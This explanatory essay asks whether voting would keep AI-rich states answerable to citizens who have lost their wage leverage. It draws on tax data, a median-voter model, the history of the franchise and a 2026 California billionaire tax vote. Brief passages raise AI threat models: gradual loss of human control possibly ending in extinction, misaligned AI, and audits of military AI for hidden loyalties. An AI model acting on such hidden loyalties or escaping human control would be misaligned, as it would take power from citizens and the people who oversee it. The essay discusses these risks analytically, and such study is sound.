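# Will universal suffrage keep AI-rich states answerable to citizens?

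## The argument that states living off AI will stop serving their citizens

Universal suffrage is the right of nearly all adult citizens to vote. It is the main formal power that people in a democracy hold over their government, but they have always had informal leverage too. Governments need citizens to do the work that produces the country's income, pay taxes, staff the army and the police, and obey most laws without coercion, and citizens can refuse to do these things. Since 2025, several writers on artificial intelligence have asked what would happen to government if citizens lost this leverage but kept the vote.

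The premise is that AI systems and robots will do almost every job better and more cheaply than people. Wages would then shrink, and most income would be AI rents, meaning income that goes to the owners of AI systems, chips, energy and land, and to the states that tax them, without depending on most people's work. A government living on AI rents would resemble a rentier state, which gets most of its revenue from a resource such as oil and little from taxing its people.

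Two works explain why that should worry citizens. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays, that states and companies will lose their incentive to invest in people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, which requires neither a coup nor a machine revolt. The two works have much in common but give the vote rather different roles.

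### The loss of a return on people

Drago and Laine start with two reasons why large organisations treat ordinary people well. People offer a return on investment, usually as taxes or profits, and they affect who stays in power, either by voting or by posing a credible threat to the regime.

The first reason explains much of what modern governments do. A state that taxes its people's output can collect more by making them more productive, so it has a fiscal motive to build schools and roads, run reliable courts, let information circulate and provide a safety net for people who take risks. These measures also lift people out of poverty and make it easier for them to complain. Citizens therefore gain bargaining power from both their votes and their economic output, and governments sometimes give in to them even when it is to the government's disadvantage.

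When AI replaces labour, companies stop hiring, and wages fall away along with the income tax on them. The state then gets its money from the companies that build and use AI. Educating a child no longer raises future revenue, and a state seeking power or wealth does better by helping AI companies build better models. Governments therefore become, in Drago and Laine's words, "incentivized to decimate public funding". A common reply is that some jobs will survive because people prefer a human to do them. Drago and Laine answer that parents may well still want human teachers, but the state will have lost its reason to fund the schools.

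Drago and Laine doubt that the state could simply tax the AI companies and pay everyone a universal basic income (UBI), a regular sum with no conditions attached. One of their reasons is that states compete, so a country that diverts its AI companies' profits to its citizens could fall behind one that lets the companies reinvest them.

The argument repeatedly compares AI to oil. Like oil, AI takes immense capital to exploit, a few firms and states are likely to control it, and its owners can profit from it without needing the wider population. Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the oil curse. Oil wells need some workers and eventually run dry, which gives an oil state a long-term reason to develop other industries. AI keeps improving, and it can replace soldiers and officials as well as workers. Political scientists disagree about how much oil has harmed government,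 and the strength of the analogy depends on that evidence.

Drago and Laine concede that incentives do not guarantee outcomes, because cultures and institutions change slowly. They trace states' growing concern for their people over the past few centuries to three causes: the moral and political changes that followed the Enlightenment, rising wealth and better technology, and the material incentives just described. AI would add to wealth and technology, have mixed effects on the moral and political changes, and reverse only the incentives. The prediction therefore depends on how much of the growing concern was due to incentives. Drago and Laine think incentives were the main cause in the long run, because states that choose uncompetitive arrangements lose out to those that do not. Readers who give more credit to ideas or wealth have reason to expect less damage.

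### How rich democracies pay for themselves now

Drago and Laine propose judging whether the curse has begun by looking at where governments get their money. They put corporate taxes at 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, 38 mostly rich countries) in 2022. They compare this with oil's share of state revenue, which is about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. By their measure, the curse is taking hold when rich countries' accounts look more like Norway's and Saudi Arabia's.

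OECD members do not yet look like states that live off AI. The table draws on the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) and groups the shares of total tax revenue for 2023, the latest year with final figures for every member. The average weights each country equally.

| | Personal income tax and social security contributions | Taxes on consumption | Corporate income tax | Property and other taxes |
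|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD average | 49.2% | 31.3% | 11.9% | 7.7% |
| United States | 63.5% | 16.6% | 8.6% | 11.4% |
| United Kingdom | 49.3% | 30.2% | 9.7% | 10.9% |
| Ireland | 46.7% | 26.2% | 21.5% | 5.6% |
| Norway | 45.2% | 23.0% | 28.8% | 2.9% |

The first column slightly overstates what governments take from work, because personal income tax also falls on pensions, investments and the self-employed. But employees' earnings supplied most of the personal income tax in all 29 countries for which the OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025* (2025) broke it down by source. Consumption taxes also depend indirectly on work, since most households spend what they earn.

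The average OECD country is far from being a rentier state. In 2023 it collected about 17% of GDP in personal income tax and social security contributions, and 3.8% in corporate income tax. If the first two vanished, corporate receipts would have to grow more than fivefold to fill the gap. The latest shift is, if anything, towards taxing labour. In 2024 personal income tax rose as a share of GDP in 28 of the 36 countries with data, and social security contributions rose in 26. One small sign of a shift the other way is that the share of personal income tax that came from employees' earnings fell in two-thirds of 29 countries between 2011 and 2023.

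The figures also show that the proposed test is rough. Ireland's high corporate share reflects the profits that foreign multinationals book there, and few people would call it a rentier state. Norway is on Drago and Laine's list of rentier states, yet it collects nearly half its taxes from personal incomes and social contributions. Tax figures do understate its reliance on oil, because they leave out the state's earnings from the oil assets it owns. But Norway does not meet the stricter definition, which requires that a state take little from its people. This matters because Norway is the oil state others hope to imitate, and it has never stopped taxing its voters.

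### Explicit and implicit control

Kulveit and colleagues raise a similar worry with a broader argument. They distinguish two ways people keep a state working in their interest. Explicit control consists of deliberate acts such as voting or taking part in public consultations. Implicit control comes from the state's dependence on people. A government that needs willing workers, taxpayers and soldiers to function has to keep them reasonably content, whether or not anyone has voted for that.

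They suspect that implicit control matters more, and that its importance is easy to miss because nobody has seen a state without it. Following the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, they attribute much of the growth of responsive government to rulers' need for labour, taxes and military service. States needed an educated workforce to compete economically and a motivated army to fight wars, so they invested in schools and extended political rights. This history is evidence about how people gained those rights, but it does not settle whether the rights lapse once rulers no longer have that need.

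The paper discusses separately three ways in which states depend on their citizens. The first is tax revenue. Like Drago and Laine, the paper argues that a government funded by AI profits has less reason to develop people's skills, and that citizens who pay little tax may take less part in politics.

Governments also currently depend on their citizens to serve as soldiers and police. If a government does too much harm to the population, its soldiers and police might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers and whole units can also refuse orders. Autonomous weapons and automated policing would weaken both checks. Better surveillance would weaken a third check, the possibility of protest or revolution, because a state that can predict unrest can stop it early.

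Citizens rely on laws to make claims against the state, and people write those laws, interpret them and decide how strictly to enforce them. If AI systems took over drafting laws and judging cases, people would have less discretion. The law might also become too complex for people to use without an AI's help.

Governments would have reasons to make these changes even if nobody wanted to weaken the public. Rival states would be making them too, and automated administration is cheaper and more consistent. An AI official, provided the state can control it, also does not take bribes, build a faction or refuse orders on grounds of conscience.

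### Elections that continue but decide less

States could stop serving their citizens without anyone abolishing elections. Kulveit and colleagues imagine a country where crime falls, public services improve and people keep voting for what they prefer, but their votes no longer determine the important decisions. They describe several ways this could happen, which fall into two groups.

Some of the problems concern knowledge. Politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is. Voters find policy harder to understand and so harder to criticise. A parliamentary committee can question a human official, but reviewing an AI system's decision may require more AI. These problems could arise even in a country whose tax revenue still came entirely from its citizens.

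The rest are about motive. Once citizens contribute little, the state has, as the paper puts it, "less need to cater to the actual needs of voters", and it loses less by rolling back their civil liberties. The democratic objection most directly contests this second claim. Elected politicians need votes to stay in office, so they should still have to please voters even if the state no longer needs to tax them. Kulveit and colleagues mostly describe what might happen. Their real-world example is the rentier state, and they do not point to an established democracy that has gone this way.

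Drago and Laine give the vote more weight from the outset. They include it in their second reason why powerful actors care about people, and losing jobs does not directly remove it. Yet when they predict what governments will do, they argue almost entirely from the loss of the first reason, the return that people provide. Their account of autocracies is more complete. Some oil monarchies built welfare states because they feared revolt, but Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and cheap drones to make revolt hopeless, so rulers would have neither reason to care about their subjects. They conclude that autocracies with labour-replacing AI will succumb to the curse and that "democracy is likely a necessary precondition" for escaping it.

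In discussing remedies, Drago and Laine write that a stable and effective democracy can override the incentives of capital and let voters put their own goals ahead of those of their elites. They suggest a public fund with stakes in highly automated companies that would pay a set share to citizens, and constitutional duties to meet basic needs. Defenders of the democratic objection expect voters to demand something close to this. The two sides disagree about whether such measures would last, because Drago and Laine do not think institutions will hold on their own once the incentives have turned against them.

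### Poverty, dependence and the loss of human control

Discussion of these works often runs together three outcomes that call for different answers.

In the first, citizens become poor. Drago and Laine warn that people may be unable to earn even a subsistence wage, with nobody obliged to support them. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI companies could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities more expensive even as the economy booms. The democratic objection is strongest here, because poor voters in a rich country have an obvious interest in redistribution. But they need elections that can still change tax rates to get it.

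In the second, citizens are comfortable but powerless. Drago and Laine's best case under present trends is a richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well but social mobility has ended and people without capital have no chance of affecting the wider world. In a worse version, a permanent aristocracy of AI owners holds nearly unchecked power. A generous UBI does not remove this worry, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that it could make matters worse. A state depends on the people it taxes, but if they come to live on its payments, they depend on it and it gains economic leverage over them. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of Kulveit's co-authors, said in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that people with no income except a UBI could get ahead only by pressing the government to give their group more, and that many would become more or less full-time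 activists. But such activism makes sense only if the government responds to pressure, so Duvenaud is describing citizens who depend on the state more than citizens whose votes count for nothing.

In the third outcome, all humans lose control, including politicians and the owners of AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues think this could follow from the same gradual process and could end in extinction. Voting offers little protection here, because voters act through officials, who would no longer be in charge. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay responding to the paper, rates this kind of outcome about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend. The essay also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad in itself, since a well-aligned system might give people more effective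 control over their situation than flawed human leaders do. Extreme concentration of power is a different problem for voters, because those who hold the AI rents are people, whom a working democracy can tax and regulate.

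## The democratic objection: voters would tax and share the income from AI

People who make the democratic objection accept that AI may leave most workers unable to earn a wage, but deny that citizens would also lose their power. They argue that voters would still choose the government, which could still tax, and that a majority with no other income would insist that it tax the owners of AI and pay out the proceeds.

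### Taxation by force

The fullest informal statement of this view is a comment on *The benevolence of the butcher*, a 2023 online essay. Its title alludes to Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the butcher's self-interest, not his benevolence. The essayist thinks AI would break that arrangement. Factory owners now get rich by employing people and selling to them. If AI and robots did all the work, a group of perhaps 10,000 owners could trade among themselves and abandon everyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI had proposed a tax on capital to pay Americans a basic income. The essayist thinks they would then be living on the owners' charity, because people whose work nobody wants cannot strike, and a robot army could be relied on to put down a revolt.

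The commenter agrees that labour will eventually have no real economic value, but disagrees with most of the essayist's conclusions. The commenter argues that states collect taxes by threatening force, so they do not rely on companies' generosity. A state that owned AI capital itself would not need the threat. Citizens would not depend on the state's generosity either, because they could vote the government out.

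The commenter then applies the same argument to owners. Owners hold nearly all their wealth through legal title and the expectation that police and courts will back it, not through physical strength. If people without leverage are at somebody's mercy, so are shareholders, and shareholders have kept their property for a long time.

AI might even give voters more power. Laws take effect through officials and soldiers, who may bend or ignore them, whereas machines could reliably do what their designers intended, so the written law would matter more. The commenter sees no reason why this should help owners, who have legal control of their assets, more than the government, which has legal control of the army and the power to tax. Kulveit and colleagues expect much the same change but fear it, because they see the freedom of soldiers and officials to refuse orders as one of the checks on bad government.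 Both sides think AI could carry out orders more faithfully than people do, but they disagree about whether the orders would still come from the voters.

The essayist replied that today's balance exists because everyone needs everyone else. Without that need, institutions might last for a while through inertia, but people at the top would gradually discover what they could get away with. In the essayist's view, feudalism crumbled once industry and firearms made it obsolete. The commenter doubted that American democracy survives mainly because labour earns 60% of income instead of nothing. Even without valuable labour, the commenter thought, a democracy would be far more stable than a monarchy because it has a better way of settling who rules next. Kings and shareholders are both examples of power that outlives its physical basis, but they give little indication of how long such power lasts.

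The commenter also conceded that governments now tax capital gains inefficiently, would not raise much that way, and are unlikely to reform the system until they absolutely have to. If they fail to reform it, median incomes could fall very far below the average.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* treats tax as less of a problem. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners of capital. If they do, the essay says people can "easily" tax them at more than 50% and keep the money, but it gives no argument that this would be easy. It also accepts that, once states lose their incentive to look after citizens, power could end up with a fairly small number of owners, executives and officials, which is most of what Drago and Laine fear.

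### The rate the median voter would choose

A standard economic model of why voters redistribute income comes from *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (Meltzer and Richard, 1981). In it, a government taxes all income at one flat rate and divides the revenue equally, so anyone with a below-average income gets back more than they pay. A few very high incomes pull the mean well above the median, the income of the person in the middle, so a majority gains from some redistribution. Voters don't choose to tax away all income because taxes shrink the economy. When the tax rate is the only question, the rate preferred by the median voter can beat any other in a majority vote. That rate rises as the median income falls further below the mean.

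A simplified version shows what this could mean if AI took most people's wages. The numbers are illustrative and do not forecast anything. Set the mean income at 1 and let *m* be the median voter's income, so that *m* = 0.7 means 70% of the mean. A tax at rate *t* raises *t* per person, less a waste of *ct*²/2, where *c* measures how much damage taxes do. The waste grows with the square of the rate because high taxes do disproportionately more harm than low ones. The median voter ends up with

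(1 − *t*)*m* + *t* − *ct*²/2.

A slightly higher rate costs this voter *m* for each unit of tax and brings in 1 − *ct*. The voter wants the rate to rise until the two are equal, which happens at

*t* = (1 − *m*)/*c*.

With *c* = 2 and *m* = 0.7, roughly the ratio for American household incomes, the median voter wants a tax rate of 15%. If AI cuts *m* to 0.1, the preferred rate triples to 45%. The table adds two cases with lower and higher waste.

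| Median income before tax (mean = 1) | Waste *c* | Chosen tax rate | Median voter's final income | Growth in mean income needed to match the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2 | 15% | 0.72 | none |
| 0.1 | 2 | 45% | 0.30 | 2.4-fold |
| 0.1 | 1 | 90% | 0.51 | 1.4-fold |
| 0.1 | 4 | 22.5% | 0.20 | 3.6-fold |

Poorer voters do choose much more redistribution, as the objection predicts, but it does not restore what they lost. In the second row, the tax triples what the median voter gets, but still leaves that voter with less than half of the earlier share. The economy would have to grow to 2.4 times its size for that voter to break even, which takes about 44 years at 2% a year and about nine at 10%. People who expect explosive growth from AI can reasonably find this reassuring, but it offers no such reassurance to those who expect AI to replace workers without making the economy grow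 much faster.

The waste caused by taxation matters as much as the vote in determining the tax rate. At *c* = 2, revenue peaks at a rate of 50%, so even a voter with no income would not want a higher rate. Taxing the wages of AI systems at more than 50%, which *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes as easy, makes sense only if the tax causes less waste than *c* = 2 implies.

The change may also come more slowly than the table suggests. In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) points out that workers' share of national income was already falling rapidly before the AI boom. He does not expect mass unemployment, but he expects AI to speed up this decline by slowing wage growth. A gradual fall would give voters time to raise taxes in steps, but they could equally wait for the emergency that the butcher commenter thinks tax reform requires.

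### What inequality buys

The waste from redistribution would arguably fall just when voters needed it to. In *Inequality <> Democracy <> ASI*, frmsaul (2026) describes liberal democracy as a bargain that most voters dislike, in which they put up with inequality in return for economic growth. In this account, elites have to keep persuading voters that growth is good for them personally and that it requires low taxes on capital gains, weak estate taxes and no wealth tax. This is easier when voters own a piece of the economy, as many Americans do through pension accounts and homes. Once AI does all the work and allocates all the capital, inequality no longer produces any growth, and frmsaul expects voters to notice at once and vote against it. This is the reason for the title's advice to pick two of inequality, democracy and ASI (artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people).

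In the model, this lowers *c*. Meltzer and Richard's waste came from people working less when taxes on their pay rose, and taxes can't discourage people from doing work that AI already does. If *c* halved to 1, the median voter would choose a 90% tax and end up with about half the mean income.

But taxes can do harm in other ways. Heavy taxes discourage the saving that pays for data centres and power stations, unless the state invests the money itself. Owners can also move their capital abroad. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay that applies the economist Thomas Piketty's work on wealth to advanced AI, concludes that after full automation only a worldwide and steeply progressive tax on capital, or on the income from it, could keep inequality from becoming extreme. Without one, almost everything would eventually belong to whichever of the richest families at the time of the transition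 saved and invested most. National electorates cannot vote for a worldwide tax, and a country that acts alone may lose capital. In the table's last row, which covers this case, voters settle for 22.5% and the median voter gets a fifth of the mean.

According to frmsaul, voters tolerate inequality because of what elites have persuaded them to believe about growth. But elites could continue to persuade them after that belief becomes false, which is a further difficulty for frmsaul's prediction.

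### Whether democracies redistribute

Rich democracies already support many people who do not work. The policy writer Matt Bruenig (2026) argues in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state* that the welfare state has already solved the problem of giving an income to people without jobs, and that more productive technology makes this solution easier to afford. His editor added that whether countries will adopt it "is another matter entirely".

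Pensioners are perhaps the best example in support of the democratic objection. They cannot strike and few of them could fight, yet public pensions are among the largest items in most rich countries' budgets, and politicians are wary of cutting them. But pensioners paid in for decades, and today's workers support the system partly because they expect to retire. Neither reason for supporting pensions would apply to a generation that had never worked.

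Cross-country evidence gives the objection partial support. Acemoglu, Naidu, Restrepo and Robinson (2015), in *Democracy, Redistribution, and Inequality*, tracked what happened to taxes and incomes after countries became democratic. They found a robust rise in taxes as a share of GDP but no robust change in inequality. They suggest that the rich may capture a new democracy, that the middle class may direct the spending to itself, or that democracy may open up opportunities that some people exploit better than others. The tax result is encouraging for AI because it suggests that voters do get governments to collect money, but the money need not go to those who have least. An electorate in which nearly everyone has lost their wages would differ from all of these cases, because the middle class and the poor would have much the same interest.

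But that study looked at countries that were extending the vote, while the AI question concerns established democracies where income inequality is growing. The United States does not fit the model well. Since 1980, its pre-tax inequality has risen, yet its top federal income tax rate has fallen from 70% to 37%.

One explanation is that American policy follows the wishes of the rich. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) compared 1,779 proposed policy changes with the opinions of people at the middle of the income distribution, people at the 90th percentile, and organised interest groups. After controlling for the views of the affluent and the interest groups, it found that the preferences of average citizens had almost no effect on policy.

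Critics have weakened that finding considerably. *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (Bashir, 2015) showed that the statistical method behind it tends to greatly underestimate average citizens' influence. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) re-examined the same 1,779 proposals and found that majorities of the middle class and of the rich agreed on about nine in ten. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%.

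That is far from oligarchy, but it offers only limited reassurance about AI. Much of the time, average Americans get what they want because richer Americans want it too. The two groups would disagree about a tax that takes half of all AI income and gives it to everyone else. The people paying that tax would also be far richer than those at the 90th percentile in these studies.

### California votes on a billionaire tax

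Many proposals for sharing AI income are about how to distribute it. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho classify the main schemes for universal benefits but set aside how a state would raise the revenue. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly whatever people can. Two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, have also published ideas for life after AGI, and *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* lists public wealth funds, shorter working weeks and a modernised tax system among them.

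Raising the money is harder. In the November 2026 midterm elections, Californians voted on Proposition 40, a one-time tax of 5% on billionaires' wealth. The healthcare workers' union behind it expected it to raise $100 billion for healthcare and education, or about $2,500 for each resident of the state. Voters rejected it by 52.8% to 47.2%, as Hwang reported in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked* (2026).

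The tax did not single out AI, but some of Silicon Valley's wealthiest executives helped fund the campaign against it. The vote came close to the conditions of the median-voter model because voters decided a single tax question directly and almost none of them would have owed anything. In the model, such voters reject a tax only if they expect it to do a lot of damage. Some may have feared that billionaires would leave the state. The opponents argued publicly that a one-time tax would not fix California's finances. Along with billionaires, they included the state's main teachers' union and Democrats such as Governor Gavin Newsom.

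Opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one, yet the result would have flipped if about three voters in a hundred had switched sides. Californians approved a tax on high incomes at the same election, according to LAist's *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* (2026), so they were not against taxing the rich in general. The difference between that tax and the rejected billionaire tax could matter a great deal for AI, because much of the gain may reach owners as rising share prices, which are not taxed as income until the owners sell. Walters (2026), in *California's election featured a big showdown over taxes*, places the result in a long history of Californians rejecting or limiting taxes at the ballot box. ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026) reported the defeat alongside big wins for progressives,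 so a general swing to the right does not explain it.

Most of these voters still lived on wages or pensions, so the vote is weak evidence of how they would choose with *m* at 0.1. The passage of Proposition 42, which billionaires put on the ballot to block wealth taxes, may be more telling. Yu, Hwang and Kuang (2026), in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*, call the measure a new obstacle to any future attempt, though the union had already promised to try again in 2028. The owners of AI have the money and the motive to seek such rules early, while most voters still have jobs and little reason to object. A later majority could presumably repeal the rules, but it would have to do so before it could tax wealth.

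Lopsided campaigns might matter less if voters could easily check claims. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make policy harder for citizens to follow, but the economist Lionel Page thinks it could help them do so. In *AI and democracy* (2026), he suggests that people could use AI agents to compare politicians' statements with the evidence and with their past statements, and to monitor how politicians spend public money. In Brazil, activists began doing something similar in 2016 with Rosie, a program that flags suspicious expense claims by members of parliament.

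Page also cites an experiment with around 3,000 participants, in which people who used AI to research political questions became better at telling true information from false, by about as much as people who used an ordinary internet search. This suggests that AI does no harm to people who look for facts, but it gives less reason to think AI would transform elections where voters already had search engines. Page's hopeful scenario also requires AI systems that serve their users, from companies with little power to slant the answers. Those companies would have an obvious interest in the answer to a question such as how heavily to tax AI companies.

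### Countries with little AI to tax

The argument so far assumes that voters can tax the AI rents. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that a few countries, chiefly the United States and China, will dominate AI. A voter in Kenya or Portugal has no say in American tax policy, however democratic the United States and the voter's own country are. *The benevolence of the butcher* raises this problem for Altman's plan, because a fund that pays Americans does nothing for people elsewhere whose jobs American companies have automated.

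These countries could still tax the AI services that their residents buy, charge for minerals, energy and land, or make foreign companies pay for access to their markets. But a tax on AI services would raise little once residents have no wages to spend, and stronger countries can press them to drop such measures. Canada's digital services tax fell mostly on large American technology companies. In June 2025, a day before the first payments were due, the Canadian government announced that it would rescind the tax to restart trade talks with the United States.

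A country can also buy shares in foreign AI companies, as Norway's oil fund does with foreign companies generally, and pay the returns to its citizens. That works only for countries that already have savings, and only as long as foreign governments respect shareholders' rights. Poor countries without much capital would depend, in the essayist's phrase, on somebody else's benevolence, because they would have to ask for help from governments that their citizens cannot vote out.

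## Whether votes bind a state that no longer needs its voters

The democratic objection assumes that people who lose a vote accept the result, so that owners pay the tax the majority chose and a defeated government leaves office. Critics reply that powerful people have accepted election results because citizens could retaliate if they didn't. If so, the vote depends on that leverage, and AI would weaken both. Much of the evidence for this reply comes from the history of how ordinary people got the vote.

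### Why elites shared the vote

During the nineteenth century most Western countries extended the vote well beyond the propertied few, and redistribution on a new scale followed. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, explain the wider franchise as a way for elites to avert revolution. They argue that handouts alone would not have worked, because workers who could threaten a revolt one year might be unable to the next, and the elite could then take back whatever it had granted. In their account, the vote made the promise of redistribution credible by giving workers a lasting say over taxes. Earl Grey, the prime minister behind Britain's 1832 Reform Act, said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution", although that act mostly enfranchised the middle class.

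The promise of redistribution proved less reliable than this theory implies. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues found that new democracies raised taxes but did not consistently reduce inequality. They also found some evidence that inequality tended to rise where the middle class was not much richer than the poor. Mass job loss would narrow the gap between these two groups, so it might not unite them behind redistribution as readily as one would expect.

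Elites also needed soldiers. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied twenty countries over two centuries and found that governments taxed the rich heavily when they raised mass armies. Voters thought that if some people had to risk their lives, those who stayed at home and profited should pay. Universal suffrage alone had little effect on these taxes. Most white American men could vote long before the First World War, yet the top income tax rate was 7% in 1915 and 77% in 1918. This counts against the democratic objection, because it suggests that voters get high taxes on the rich when the state needs something from them.

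Industry also made the rich less afraid of democracy. Voters could break up a landed estate and farm the pieces, but breaking up a factory destroys much of its value. Factory owners could also threaten to invest elsewhere, and they gained from the schools that voters wanted.

Automation would reverse most of these conditions. A state with robot factories and drones would need few educated workers or conscripts. Owners would also have more to lose from elections, because voters could redistribute AI profits without disrupting production. The previous section counted this in favour of redistribution because taxes would cause less waste, but it also gives owners a stronger reason to resist democracy.

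The strength of that reason depends on whether AI wealth can move between countries. The political scientist Carles Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, expects digital know-how to cross borders easily, which would let its owners tolerate elections. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of research on why democracies arise and last, worries that AI assets could be as immobile as oil wells. Both possibilities are a problem for voters, because mobile assets are hard to tax and the owners of immobile assets have more reason to stop voters from trying to tax them.

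Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, argue that elites extended the vote because they were divided, rather than out of need or fear. When few people vote, politicians win by giving favours to particular groups, and the rest of the elite pays for them. In a large electorate such favours win too few votes, so politicians compete by offering things that benefit everyone. Elite members who were losing out therefore had a reason to want more voters. Lizzeri and Persico point to Victorian Britain, where growing cities badly needed clean water and sewers. On this account, automation leaves the case for a wide electorate intact as long as enough of the elite wants public services, but owners who can buy their own power, security and medicine may not want them.

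### Whether the same causes keep it in place

Even if people won the vote through leverage, they might keep it after losing that leverage. The end of conscription is a partial test of this. The United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973, and France and Germany later did the same, but nobody lost the vote as a result. The top American income tax rate fell a long way, though, and Scheve and Stasavage think the end of mass armies weakened the case for taxing the rich. The test is far from conclusive, because governments had other reasons to cut taxes and citizens still had leverage as workers, but it suggests that people can keep the vote while getting less from it.

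Economic leverage does not guarantee the vote either. Southern US states stripped black workers of the vote while their economies depended heavily on those workers. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904, although the US Constitution forbade states to deny the vote because of race. The workers could not organise safely, and the federal government had stopped enforcing their rights. Without that enforcement, neither the constitutional guarantee nor the economy's need for their labour protected their vote.

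Evidence from rich countries is more encouraging. Boix counts 69 democratic breakdowns between 1800 and 2007, half of them in countries with incomes below $2,500 per head (in 1996 dollars) and none in countries above $10,000. He sees elections as a way for democracies to repair themselves, because politicians who fear defeat respond to new hardships before voters give up on the system. He adds that this works only if the hardships are not too sudden or severe and the rich have not captured the politicians.

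There are two reasons to discount this record. First, Boix's count ends in 2007, and in 2020 the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre that rates political systems, stopped classing Hungary as a democracy even though it was well above his line. Second, every rich democracy in the count needed its workers. Von Knebel thinks democracies have survived partly because they were better at innovation, war and handling information, and he expects AI to give autocracies many of the same advantages. He also cites research finding that wealth makes democratic decline less likely to start but does not help to stop it. Only about a fifth of democracies in decline avoided a full breakdown.

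### The cost of refusing

If citizens lost their economic leverage, other restraints would have to outweigh what the people in control gain by refusing to share. Suppose a country produces 100 units a year, and sharing the proceeds with citizens costs the people in control 25. If they refuse, half the workforce goes on strike. When labour produces 60 of the 100 units, the strike costs them 30, so they do better by sharing. When labour produces only 5, the strike costs them 2.5, so refusing leaves them 22.5 better off.

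| Output that depends on labour | Cost of the strike | What other restraints must be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | nothing |
| 50 | 25 | nothing |
| 20 | 10 | at least 15 |
| 5 | 2.5 | at least 22.5 |

One such restraint is the risk of failure. A government that cancels an election or ignores the result may fall and lose everything. In the last row, the people in control keep 75 units if they share and 97.5 if they successfully refuse. If they care only about the average outcome, a 23% chance of losing everything makes sharing the better choice, and a smaller chance would persuade cautious people. Automation is dangerous because it could lower this chance at the same time as it makes strikes harmless.

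Divisions within the elite raise the risk. AI owners need courts to protect their property from each other and from the government, so they have reason to fear a ruler nobody can remove. Drago and Laine recall that Russia's oligarchs allied closely with Boris Yeltsin, and that Vladimir Putin later freed himself from them. But owners do not need universal suffrage to get protection from a ruler. British courts protected property long before most workers could vote.

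Habit is harder to assess. Officials hand over power after an election partly because everyone around them expects it. The butcher commenter found kings reassuring because their power long outlived its physical basis. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud treats them as a warning, because monarchs who once owned everything ended up as figureheads. The British monarch can still legally refuse to approve an act of Parliament, but none has done so since 1708. Voters could end up with a similarly nominal right. Kings took centuries to become figureheads, though, so habit might at least give citizens some time.

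Wealth might also make owners more generous. Boix cites research suggesting that inequality stops threatening democracy in highly developed countries, perhaps because very rich people barely notice higher taxes. Whether this carries over to AI depends on whether voters ask for a fixed amount or a share of output. Suppose each doubling of wealth adds the same amount to an owner's wellbeing. If output grows from 100 to 1,000 units and citizens still ask for 25, the sacrifice feels about one-eleventh as large as before, but if they still ask for a quarter of output, it feels the same. Owners would therefore find it easy to keep people out of poverty but have no more reason than today to give them an equal share. Owners who want wealth in order to outdo their rivals may resent giving up any of it.

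### Soldiers and police who cannot refuse

Courts can rule against a government, but they rely on other people to carry out the ruling. South Korea showed this in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Protesters got in their way, many soldiers moved slowly, and 190 lawmakers got inside and voted to lift martial law. The Constitutional Court later removed Yoon from office and said in its ruling that the lawmakers had succeeded partly because soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

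Automated forces would not hesitate unless someone had designed them to. The usual proposal is to design military AI so that it refuses unlawful orders and no single person can change its instructions. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules of this kind in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), along with audits for hidden loyalties. In principle, such a system could be safer than human soldiers, some of whom do join coups. But Yoon claimed that his decree was lawful, and an AI that obeys the law would have had to decide within hours whether it was. It would be simpler to require more than one institution to approve any use of force at home, though the law would need a rule for when they disagree. A legislature is also more likely to secure these limits while the armed forces still depend on people.

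Citizens may become more disruptive before they become powerless. Duvenaud points out that states can tolerate civil disobedience partly because most people have to go to work. If 30% or 40% of the population could block roads all day, he thinks, governments would have to restrict protest to survive. Mass job loss would then cost citizens their civil liberties because protest had become too effective. In the example, by contrast, refusal is tempting because citizens can do so little.

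Surveillance might help a government prevent such unrest, but AI has limits there too. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes a dilemma for any ruler who uses AI to predict dissent. If the system flags people readily, the ruler will punish many innocent people and provoke a backlash, but a stricter system will miss real opponents. Better technology does not remove the problem, because serious opponents are rare and people change their behaviour to avoid detection. Suppose 5,000 of a country's 50 million adults are planning resistance, and a system catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag 4,500 real opponents and about 500,000 innocent people.

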